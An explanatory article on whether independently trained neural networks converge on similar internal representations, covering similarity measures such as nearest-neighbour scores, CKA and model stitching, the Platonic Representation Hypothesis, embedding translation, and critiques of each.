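# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks

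## What it means for two networks to represent the world alike

Representational convergence is the claim that separately trained neural networks come to organize their inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as the networks become more capable. Researchers have tested versions of it since the mid-2010s, first on image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and later on networks with different designs, training data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text, images or sound). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave the claim its best-known form, which is that such networks are approaching a single shared statistical model of the world. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "similar" means. The word has several technical meanings, and two networks can be similar in one sense but not in another.

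A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights and passes the results on. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs are good enough. If two language models, A and B, are both given the words "dog", "wolf", "cat", "jellyfish" and "octopus", a researcher can record how strongly each unit in one layer of each model responds to "dog". That list of numbers, a vector, is the model's representation of "dog" at that layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), which introduces the subject with similar animal names, compares the procedure to taking a snapshot of activity in one region of a brain.

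Networks A and B count as independently trained if they come from separate training runs with separate starting weights, even if those runs share a developer, methods, and most of their data.

### Why the raw vectors do not compare

Comparing A's vector for "dog" with B's number by number doesn't show whether the two networks represent it alike. The vectors may have different numbers of entries, for example if A has 4,000 units in the layer and B has 5,000. Even when the widths are equal, the order of the units is arbitrary. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units within a layer, and shuffling their outgoing connections to match, produces an equivalent network. Suppose A has two units and its vector for "dog" is (1, 0). If B is a copy of A with the two units swapped, its vector is (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, which normally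 means they are unrelated, even though A and B are the same network.

Two networks can represent the same information with different numbers. One network's values may all be ten times larger, or the information may lie along rotated axes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists the changes that researchers commonly treat as mere differences of description. These are reordering the neurons, rotation, uniform scaling, constant shifts and, most permissively, any invertible linear map, with or without a shift.

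The pattern of relations inside a network stays the same under reordering, rotation and uniform scaling. If a network places "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "jellyfish", shuffling its units doesn't change that. So to compare two networks, researchers measure which inputs are alike within each one, then compare the two patterns. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

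The usual within-network measure is the kernel:

K(x, y) = f(x) · f(y)

Here f(x) is the network's vector for input x, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. For n inputs, the kernel fills an n-by-n table regardless of how many units the layer has, so tables from wide and narrow networks can be compared cell by cell. Neuroscientists had already used this approach in representational similarity analysis, which compares such tables across brain regions, individuals and species.

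In this toy example, the chosen layer has two units in each model, and every vector has length 1. A single angle therefore determines each vector, and the kernel is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The angles below are invented.

| Word | Angle in A | Angle in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | 10° | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 10° | 35° | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
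| cat | 30° | 0° | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| jellyfish | 100° | 90° | octopus, cat | octopus, wolf | 1 |
| octopus | 120° | 115° | jellyfish, cat | jellyfish, wolf | 1 |

In model A, the kernel value for "dog" and "wolf" is cos 10°, or 0.98, and the value for "dog" and "cat" is cos 30°, or 0.87. In model B, the corresponding values are 0.91 and 0.98. "Dog" is therefore closer to "wolf" in A and closer to "cat" in B.

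### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the last three columns of that table. For each input i, take the set S_A(i) of its k nearest neighbours in A and the set S_B(i) of its k nearest in B. Count the members the sets have in common, divide by k, and average over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

With k = 2, the five words share 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 neighbours. The sum is 8 out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.8.

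The score depends only on which inputs are among the k nearest neighbours, not on their order or distances. A and B differ on whether the dog is closest to the wolf or to the cat, but this does not affect the score. Nor does anything beyond the k-th neighbour. A high score shows that inputs have largely the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but the networks may still disagree on how the clusters relate to one another, such as whether sea creatures lie nearer to plants or to mammals.

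Huh and colleagues chose this measure after trying CKA, the measure described next, and finding only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is fair, but readers may want to keep in mind that Huh and colleagues made it after CKA had given a less interesting result.

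A score also has to be compared with what chance would produce. With five items and k = 2, each neighbour set contains half of the four other items, so two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, and 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, the setting in which Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Raw scores can mislead in other ways too, so they need to be calibrated against scores computed after shuffling the pairing of inputs, as the section on image and language models explains. Scores also depend on the inputs used. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, warned in Quanta Magazine that a result from one dataset may not carry over to a more unusual one.

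### Comparing whole tables

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every cell of the kernel table. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the comparison of networks. Write A's vectors for the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and B's as the rows of a matrix Y. Subtract from each column its own average, which is the centring. Then linear CKA is

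CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks opaque, but it equals something simple: multiply each cell of A's (centred) kernel table by the matching cell of B's, and add up all the products. The denominator removes the overall size of the two tables. So linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read off as one long list. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap at all.

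For the five toy words, CKA is about 0.89, mostly because A and B share one broad contrast, between land mammals and sea creatures. Their different placing of dogs, wolves and cats barely lowers it. CKA typically behaves this way because it weights each direction in the vector space by how much of the variation among inputs lies along it. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layer before the output in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class. A high CKA therefore shows that two networks agree on the largest contrasts, but they may still disagree on many finer ones.

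CKA is unaffected by rotation, reordering, constant shifts and uniform scaling. It does respond to the stretching of single directions, and there it parts company with an older statistic: canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted combinations of units in A and in B that correlate most strongly across inputs, and so disregards any invertible linear map. To decide between such measures Kornblith and colleagues devised a sanity check. They trained ten networks of one design from different random starts, took each layer in turn, and looked for the most similar layer in another of the ten. A good measure should pick out the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation and its variants managed between 1.4% and 15.1%. (On Transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures passed, so the gap is partly a matter of which networks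 one tests.)

### Joining two networks

Model stitching takes a more hands-on route: build a hybrid and see whether it works. Take the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, and freeze both. Put one small trainable layer between them, usually a linear map, and train only that layer on A's task. An input now passes through the first part of B, then the map, then the last part of A. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus A's own error:

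penalty = error(late A ∘ map ∘ early B) − error(A)

A penalty near zero means A's late layers perform about as well with B's representation as with A's. A penalty below zero means they perform better with B's.

The map between B's early layers and A's late layers has to be simple, so Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) use a single linear layer in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. With no map, the hybrid fails even when B is merely a reshuffled copy of A. If all of A's late layers are retrained, the hybrid can do well whatever sits below them, and the test may fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. To check that the linear layer was not doing the learning itself, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

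Stitching ignores information the task does not need. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, although nothing useful has changed. The stitching layer can discard the noise. But the result holds only for that task, so two networks could stitch perfectly for telling cats from dogs and arrange everything else differently. A low penalty shows that B's early layers carry the information A's late layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert. It is weak evidence of similar geometry, since the linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others.

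Stitching is more informative than CKA or the neighbour score in two ways. First, it can show an asymmetry that the other two, being symmetric, cannot: B's early layers may work well with A's later layers while A's early layers work badly with B's. Second, it measures the difference in lost accuracy. A drop of three percentage points has a definite meaning, whereas it is hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. The methods can also disagree about the same pair of networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared image networks trained with labels against networks trained without them, CKA values ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, while stitching the same kinds of network added at most about 5% error.

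### Alike inside, alike in output, alike in values

All of these scores measure representational similarity, the degree to which two networks' internal vectors represent the same inputs as alike. Functional similarity is the degree to which the networks give the same outputs, regardless of their internal vectors. Two networks can be similar in either sense without being similar in the other.

Two copies of an image classifier can be identical in every layer before the last and still give different outputs, for example if the last layer of one is rewired to output "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog. Any representational measure gives the earlier layers a perfect score, but the copies' outputs never match on photographs of cats and dogs. Conversely, two classifiers can label a thousand easy photographs identically while representing them quite differently. Klabunde and colleagues caution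 that easy inputs can make networks look functionally similar when they are not, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal the differences. The only safe inference is that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the difference. Beyond that, they conclude, representational and functional similarity scores should not be expected to correlate in general.

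Measures of similarity between internal representations are not interchangeable with measures of similarity between outputs, because output units have fixed meanings and internal units do not. If a score ignored the order of output units, it would treat "certainly a cat" and "certainly a dog" as the same answer.

Value similarity, the third kind, is how far two models prefer the same outcomes or make the same trade-offs when tested. Testers usually measure it from outputs, as they do functional similarity, but they use choices that have no answer key. Two assistants that give identical answers throughout a medical exam, and so have perfect functional similarity on it, could still disagree when a doctor asks whether to tell a frightened patient bad news tonight or wait until the family arrives. Their representations might match too. Both models could place "candour" close to "honesty" and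 far from "deceit", because a network can encode what candour is without tending to favour it. Conversely, two models with quite different internal layouts could make the same choice every time.

### From convergent learning to the platonic hypothesis

Li and colleagues studied this question in 2015 under the name "convergent learning". They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether the networks also matched internally, they paired units across networks by how closely their activity correlated over a large set of photographs. Many units in the first layer had a nearly perfect match in the other network. For others, the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3, and these units seemed to represent features that the other network had not learned, at least not in any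 single unit. Li and colleagues described the networks as sharing a core representation but differing in some rare features.

In the same year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching. According to Huh and colleagues, they joined a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs mostly of objects, to one trained on photographs of places, and the hybrid still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA and presented evidence that wider networks resemble one another more than narrow ones do, an early hint that similarity might increase with size.

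In 2021 Bansal and colleagues described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. If the second scenario is right, stitching experiments should show that parts of two good networks can be exchanged with little loss in performance, and that the early layers of a better network can improve a worse one.

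The platonic representation hypothesis goes further, claiming that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their training goals, datasets and kinds of input all differ. Huh and colleagues picture an underlying world of events, which they label Z. In this picture, images and text are two projections of Z, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and networks trained on either projection recover more and more of the statistics of Z. They published the hypothesis as a position paper, a format for arguing a view, at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

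The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that representational similarity rises with capability, and the second concerns what the networks are converging on. The first could be true and the second false if strong networks merely pick up the same quirks of the same data. Quanta Magazine makes this point about models that share a training set, and it is why comparisons across modalities are such important evidence. Huh and colleagues also allow that shared habits and hardware among AI developers could make models more alike. In their comparison of image and language models, the neighbour score rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

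Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise the more basic objection that the hypothesis cannot be true or false until someone specifies when two representations count as the same. If any invertible linear map is allowed, convergence is nearly trivial. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as the test has inputs, and the vectors are linearly independent, no measure that ignores such maps can tell two networks apart. If absolute distances must match, models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail, however similar they are in other ways. CKA and neighbour scores fall between these two standards, and in practice researchers have defined the hypothesis by their choice of score. The objection is sound, but it limits what one can conclude from the measurements rather than invalidating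 them. A stated score that rises with capability on a stated set of inputs is still a finding about networks, even if "converging on reality" remains too vague to test.

Representational convergence raises two practical questions. The first is whether separately trained models make the same mistakes in their outputs, and how much diversity an extra training run adds. People often use several models to guard against one failing, for example by having a second model review the first one's code or a panel of models vote on an answer. This helps only to the extent that the models go wrong on different inputs. The second question is whether models from separate training runs, and from competing developers, end up with values that favour the same outcomes. If they do, a fault in what one model favours is likely to turn up in the others.

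## Similarity among networks trained on the same kind of data

Two separately trained networks can differ in their random starting weights (the seed), architecture, training objective, or data. Similarity between networks that differ only in seed is hardly surprising, but similarity between networks trained on different data needs some other explanation. However, most of the large studies compare published models that differ in several of these ways at once.

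### A different seed

The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues showed that changing only the seed makes little difference at the level of whole layers. The weights can also be similar. Huh and colleagues cite work by Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) on networks that share an architecture but start from different weights. After their units are reordered to match, these networks often lie in the same "basin", a region of weight settings that all perform well. This is why engineers can sometimes merge separately trained networks of one architecture and keep some of the abilities of each.

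### A different architecture

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein fed 2,048 web texts into each model, recorded the vector after every layer, and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at that layer. For each pair of models, they then made a grid of mutual nearest-neighbour scores, with one model's layers down the side and the other's along the top.

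One of the texts introduces a training series for ice climbers. Layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B share seven of its ten nearest neighbours. By chance, two such lists would have one neighbour in common for about one text in twenty. The neighbours have no obvious connection to climbing, but many end by asking readers to follow someone on Twitter, so perhaps both layers sort texts by a surface feature. Layer 30 of the Llama model gives ten entirely different neighbours, and layer 40 of Gemma shares six of those.

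For every pair of models, the grids show higher scores where two layers sit at the same proportional depth, say a third of the way up, than where they don't. A statistical test that allows for the resemblance between adjacent layers gave a p-value below 0.02 for every pair. When the models differ greatly in size, a run of layers in one matches a run of a different length in the other. For example, the middle layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B match a much shorter run of layers in the 32-layer Mistral-7B. Middle layers are about as similar across models as early and late ones, which departs from Lenc and Vedaldi's older finding that the early layers of image networks are the easiest to exchange.

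These 24 language models pass through a similar sequence of arrangements on the way from input to output. It is less clear what we can conclude about architecture, since nearly all of them are Transformers and their developers presumably used much the same web text. At least four are instruction-tuned versions of another model on the list, so those pairs were not independently trained.

The result also depends on the inputs. When the inputs were strings of 100 random characters, the models still shared many neighbours, but the depth pattern disappeared. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers of different models did not match. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model passages from English books and the other model the German translations, scores fell and only a weak depth pattern remained. Sample size is less of a concern. *Back into Plato's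 Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to millions, and scores between models of the same modality stayed stable.

### A different objective

Image networks can learn by naming objects, by matching pictures to captions, or by filling in hidden patches of a picture. Bansal and colleagues found that stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them reduces accuracy only slightly. More recent evidence comes from world models, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it.

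Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, built world models from a fixed encoder, which turns each camera frame into vectors, and a six-layer predictor, which learns to forecast the vectors of the next frame. The predictor's design stayed the same, and only the encoder varied. Three encoders were vision transformers trained with different objectives: DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP from matching images to text, and MAE from reconstructing masked images. The fourth, ResNet, has an older convolutional design, which slides small filters across the image. The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze and handling a rope. Li, Ma and colleagues used the predictor trained on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, after ten passes through the training data, as a fixed reference for comparison because it planned well across all five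 tasks.

Over those ten passes, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to this reference in most tasks, while the ResNet predictor stayed far from it. Similarity between models was usually lower in the predictors after one pass than in the encoders, but it had often risen again by the tenth. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over that time, so some of their similarity to each other must have come from learning the task rather than from the encoders, which were somewhat alike to begin with. When training continued to about fifty passes, similarity scores rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and the task.

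Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the ResNet gap to architecture. The gap might also arise because the ResNet encoder led to a poor world model, and poor models differ from good ones. Its planner succeeded in only 26% of block-pushing trials, against about 90% for the DINOv2 planners. But in the maze it succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than the planners built on the three larger DINOv2 encoders, and its predictor still differed from the others. Poor performance therefore can't fully explain the gap. This doesn't quite establish that architecture is the cause, because the ResNet encoder also differs from the others in its training and in the format of its output vectors, which the predictor takes as input.

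They also stitched predictors together, joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another with a small trainable adapter. In the maze, every hybrid of the three transformer-based models succeeded at least 72% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, DINOv2 layers followed by SigLIP layers reached 62%, but hybrids that began with MAE layers reached only 0% or 2%. The proposed explanation is that MAE plans less well in that task, and an adapter can't supply information that MAE's early layers lack. But MAE's own late layers succeed more than half the time using the same early layers, so the early layers seem to contain the information in a form that the adapter could not convert.

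A change of objective can also be invisible on one set of inputs and plain on another. On web text, Wolfram and Schein found a strong match at every depth between the base model Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. On prompts that test instruction-following, the later layers came apart. (The tuned model started from the base model's weights, so this is evidence about what the inputs reveal and not about independent training.)

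### Different data

The two networks that Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together were trained on different datasets, but both datasets consisted of ordinary photographs and do not differ much. Huh and colleagues' study of 78 vision models covers a much greater range.

Huh and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more alike. To measure capability, they froze each of 78 models and trained a linear classifier on its representations for each of 19 image tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then sorted the models into bins by the share of tasks solved and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour scores within each bin, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Models in the higher bins resembled one another more than models in the lower bins.

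The correlation between capability and similarity is real, but the study doesn't establish that capability causes it, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. Of the 78 models, 49 are small networks of a single design, ResNet-18, trained with the same objective on 49 different image collections, many of them synthetic. Another 11 are ResNet-50s, which also differ from one another mainly in their training images. One is an untrained network, and the other 17 are vision transformers of various sizes and objectives. The weak models therefore differ largely in their training sets, some of which look nothing like photographs. The strongest bins probably contain mostly transformers trained on large collections of natural images, and such models would share an architecture and a kind of data as well as competence.

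Of the four differences, the seed seems to matter least, and the objective seems to matter rather little among transformers. Replacing a transformer with a convolutional encoder makes a larger difference, for reasons that are not fully clear. Data can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how much the datasets differ, and when they differ most, data is probably the most important of the four. This ranking is rough because none of these studies varied all four separately and used the same measure for each.

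### Translating embeddings without paired examples

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector, mostly for use in search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to translate from one embedding model's space to another's using only, say, a million vectors from each, with no text in common. Their strong platonic representation hypothesis is that this is possible for networks with the same objective and modality but different data and architectures.

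This is a more demanding test than stitching, in which a layer learns from examples with known answers. The translator has no matched pairs of vectors to learn from, so it has to rely on the shape of the two clouds of points.

Their method, vec2vec, gives each model a small input network (A₁ or A₂) that leads into a shared space, and a small output network (B₁ or B₂) that leads back out. A further network T works within the shared space. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is

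F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

and F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ runs the other way. Training adjusts all five networks together to meet four conditions:

1. Translated vectors should look like real ones. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell translations from genuine vectors of the target model, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator cannot tell apart. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
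2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own model should return unchanged.
3. A vector translated to the other model and back again should also return to where it started.
4. Two vectors that are close together before translation should be equally close afterwards.

A translator could meet the first condition by reproducing the overall cloud perfectly and still send every recipe to the place where football reports belong. The other three conditions rule out most such mix-ups.

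Each translator was trained on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The test was whether a translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any other in a pool. The first three rows below cover pairs of text embedding models built on different pretrained networks, or backbones. The last row covers CLIP, which was trained partly on images.

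| Test material | Pool size | Correct target is nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions passages | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Natural Questions passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Without translation, pairs of models with different backbones score zero on the first test. Three of the models share the BERT backbone, and their raw vectors match almost perfectly even without translation. These models may well share starting weights, in which case their agreement is not evidence of convergence.

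Jha and colleagues also report the cosine between translated and correct vectors, but a high average cosine does not mean that a method can identify the correct target. Vec2vec reached an average cosine of 0.83 when translating from the model GTR to the model E5, and optimal transport, a standard technique for matching two sets of points, reached the same average. However, vec2vec ranked the correct target first 84% of the time, while optimal transport almost never did.

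The method is fragile. Removing any one of the third condition, the fourth condition, or the contest in the shared space reduced accuracy for one pair of models from 91% to zero. With 10,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million, accuracy was 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. For two models with unrelated backbones, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed budget, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. The main results come from the best of several runs. A single successful run is enough to show that a translation exists and can be found without paired data, so this fragility weakens the hypothesis less than it might seem to.

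The word "universal" is harder to defend. On medical records, the best pair of unrelated models scored 60% and the worst 1%. Both scores are far above chance, about 0.01%, but they don't show a common representation for all text. Some of the failure may be due to the translator, which had seen little medical vocabulary, rather than the embedding models. The two sets of training vectors also came from the same collection and so had the same mix of topics, which must help a method that works by matching the sets' shapes. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the spaces with linear transformations, which is a stricter standard because a linear map can stretch one space to fit another but can't bend it.

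A thief who obtains only the embeddings from a company's database may still be able to learn about the original text. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the defunct energy company Enron into a familiar embedding space, then used an existing tool to turn them back into rough text. For some pairs of models, this text revealed something about the original email in up to 80% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o.

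### Shared neurons and features

Some individual units recur across networks, although two layers can have similar geometry even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, ran 1,600 computer-generated images through several vision models and compared the units' responses. They kept the pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest matches. The units in these pairs responded to things like edges and faces, and they appeared in models with different architectures, tasks and training data.

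Three years later Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of such neurons changes as models grow. For language they used four families of models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran two models of similar size on the same 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. A pair counted as shared if each neuron was the other's single best match. The number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the total number of neurons x:

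R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Because α is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of all neurons. From the smallest models to the largest, the total number of neurons grows about fiftyfold, from 40,000 to 2 million. With α at 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows about tenfold, so their share falls to roughly a fifth of what it was. Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone does not create the pattern. However, two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar, if neither has a better match available.

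Dravid, Bahri and colleagues attribute the falling share to competition among features for neurons. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so many neurons carry a mixture of several features, which is known as superposition. The most useful features each get a neuron nearly to themselves, and because these features are useful to any network, other networks have neurons for them too. Less useful features end up in mixtures, and each network mixes them differently. As networks grow, both groups of features grow, but the less useful group grows faster. If this explanation is right, shared neurons should respond to a narrower range of inputs in larger networks, and measurements in both language and vision confirm that they do.

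Larger networks do not necessarily have proportionally less in common. Two networks could represent the same feature in different mixtures, which a search for matching neurons would miss. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks meant to undo this mixing by re-expressing a layer's vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Wolfram and Schein describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) that used them to compare two small language models of different design, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and again found the most similarity between layers at similar depths.

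The language models in the neuron study and in Wolfram and Schein's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so it is an extrapolation to claim that the same regularities hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Two networks can have a low stitching penalty even if they have learned different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases. Networks that had learned entirely different tasks from a different modality could also be stitched into image classifiers, and so could random noise, provided it was clustered.

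This could happen, for example, with a hypothetical set of handwritten digits in which every 3 is red, every 4 is blue, and so on. Network A learns to classify the digits by shape, and network B learns to classify them by colour. B's early layers sort the images into ten clusters, one for each digit. The stitching layer then only has to move each cluster to where A's late layers classify it as that digit, and the hybrid will score very well even though B has passed on no information about shape. Clustered noise would work for the same reason. The control that Bansal and colleagues ran, stitching in an untrained network, does not detect this because an untrained network has no such clusters.

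*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024) had earlier concluded that stitching cannot show how far two models capture similar information. Defenders of the method have responded by changing how the stitching layer is trained. One option is direct matching, which trains the layer to convert B's vectors into vectors close to A's for the same inputs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this with training the layer on the task. In the digit example, direct matching would reveal the difference, since B's colours can't be used to predict where A places a slanted 3 as opposed to an upright one.

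According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training on labels is too lenient, while direct matching can be too strict because it also penalizes differences that A's later layers would ignore. The paper proposes a compromise in which the hybrid has to imitate A's internal processing from the join up to the layer before the output. It also traces the problem that Smith and colleagues found to invariances, the changes in an input to which a network does not respond. If network A ignores a change of colour and network B ignores a change of shape, the paper argues, ordinary stitching does not detect this difference. These replies accept the criticism and correct the test, but they do not validate older results that relied on the lenient version.

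*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching two networks together, based on the alignment of their kernels. The bound implies that stitching should work when the networks' representations have similar geometry, but it does not imply that networks have similar geometry whenever stitching works.

This problem mainly affects the early evidence for convergence in vision, which depends on stitching layers trained for a task. It affects nearest-neighbour scores less, because among the red 3s, a network that uses shape and one that uses colour would have different nearest neighbours. It also affects the embedding translations less, because vec2vec doesn't use labels.

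### Similar outputs from differently organized networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) question whether internal representations get better as models grow. They call this belief representational optimism and cite Huh and colleagues as one of its sources. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured representation, information that should be stored as one piece is split into several disconnected and redundant pieces. In an entangled one, functions that should be independent interfere with each other.

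Koepke and colleagues interpret work by Kumar's group and Smith's group as showing that two networks can behave alike even when their internal representations are misaligned. Similarly, two billing programs could print identical invoices until the sales tax rate changes, even if one stores the rate in a single place and the other has it typed separately into forty formulas, some of which also affect how dates are printed.

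*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper that builds on the hypothesis, attributes the problem to the difference between observing a process and intervening in it. Two representations can be equivalent on all the data that a process normally generates and still imply different results if someone changed one part of the process. This limits nearly every measurement of convergence. Nearest-neighbour scores, CKA and neuron matching all compare networks on a fixed set of inputs, and vec2vec uses vectors computed in the same way. None of them tests whether both networks respond alike when one thing is changed.

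The fractured-representation hypothesis does not contradict convergence. It concerns networks trained by the usual method of gradually adjusting weights to reduce error. Practically all the models in these comparisons were trained that way, so they could easily be disorganized in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues dispute whether the representations are good, not whether they are alike. Two networks can have a high similarity score even if both store the same information separately in many places.

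## Similarity between image models and language models

An image model trained only on pixels and a language model trained only on text have no training data in common, so quirks of a shared dataset, such as frequent requests to follow someone on Twitter, can't explain their similarity. If they still group the same things in similar ways, the most likely cause is the subject matter that the images and text share. As Isola told Quanta Magazine, "they're both shadows of the same world". Comparing vision models with language models is therefore the strongest test of the platonic representation hypothesis.

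Comparing image models with language models is an imperfect test of convergence because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and much of both ends up on the same web pages. The models' representations could therefore be similar because their training data reflect the same human interests. But this is a much weaker kind of overlap than a shared training set.

### The Wikipedia experiment

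Image models and language models have no inputs in common, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and treated each picture and its caption as one item. For each item, they listed the ten pictures nearest to its picture in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. The average count over all 1,024 items, divided by ten, is the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10.

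The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained by naming objects, filling in hidden patches (MAE), learning from unlabelled images (DINOv2) or matching pictures to captions (CLIP). Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors that a language model produces for each token of a caption. Using only the last token's vector gave no strong signal, so the result depends on such choices. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so they scored every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

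Language models that predicted web text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. Language models more similar to the vision model DINOv2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CLIP was the vision model most similar to the language models, which is unsurprising because it was trained on captions as well as images.

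The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. The score may be so far below 1 partly because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues tested this using pictures with very detailed descriptions. A language model summarized each description to various lengths, and the longer versions scored higher. They suggest that two representations can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. This limits agreement between pictures and text, because a photograph cannot show that somebody believes in freedom of speech and a paragraph cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse.

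Huh and colleagues cite older evidence that vision and language models are compatible. Merullo and colleagues (2022) joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model produced good captions. But they trained the map on the captioning task, so the result has the same weakness as other task-trained stitching.

### How much of the score is chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width (the number of units per layer) and depth (the number of layers) both raise similarity scores by chance. Larger models are wider and deeper, and they are also usually more capable, so the scores would rise with capability even among networks that had nothing in common.

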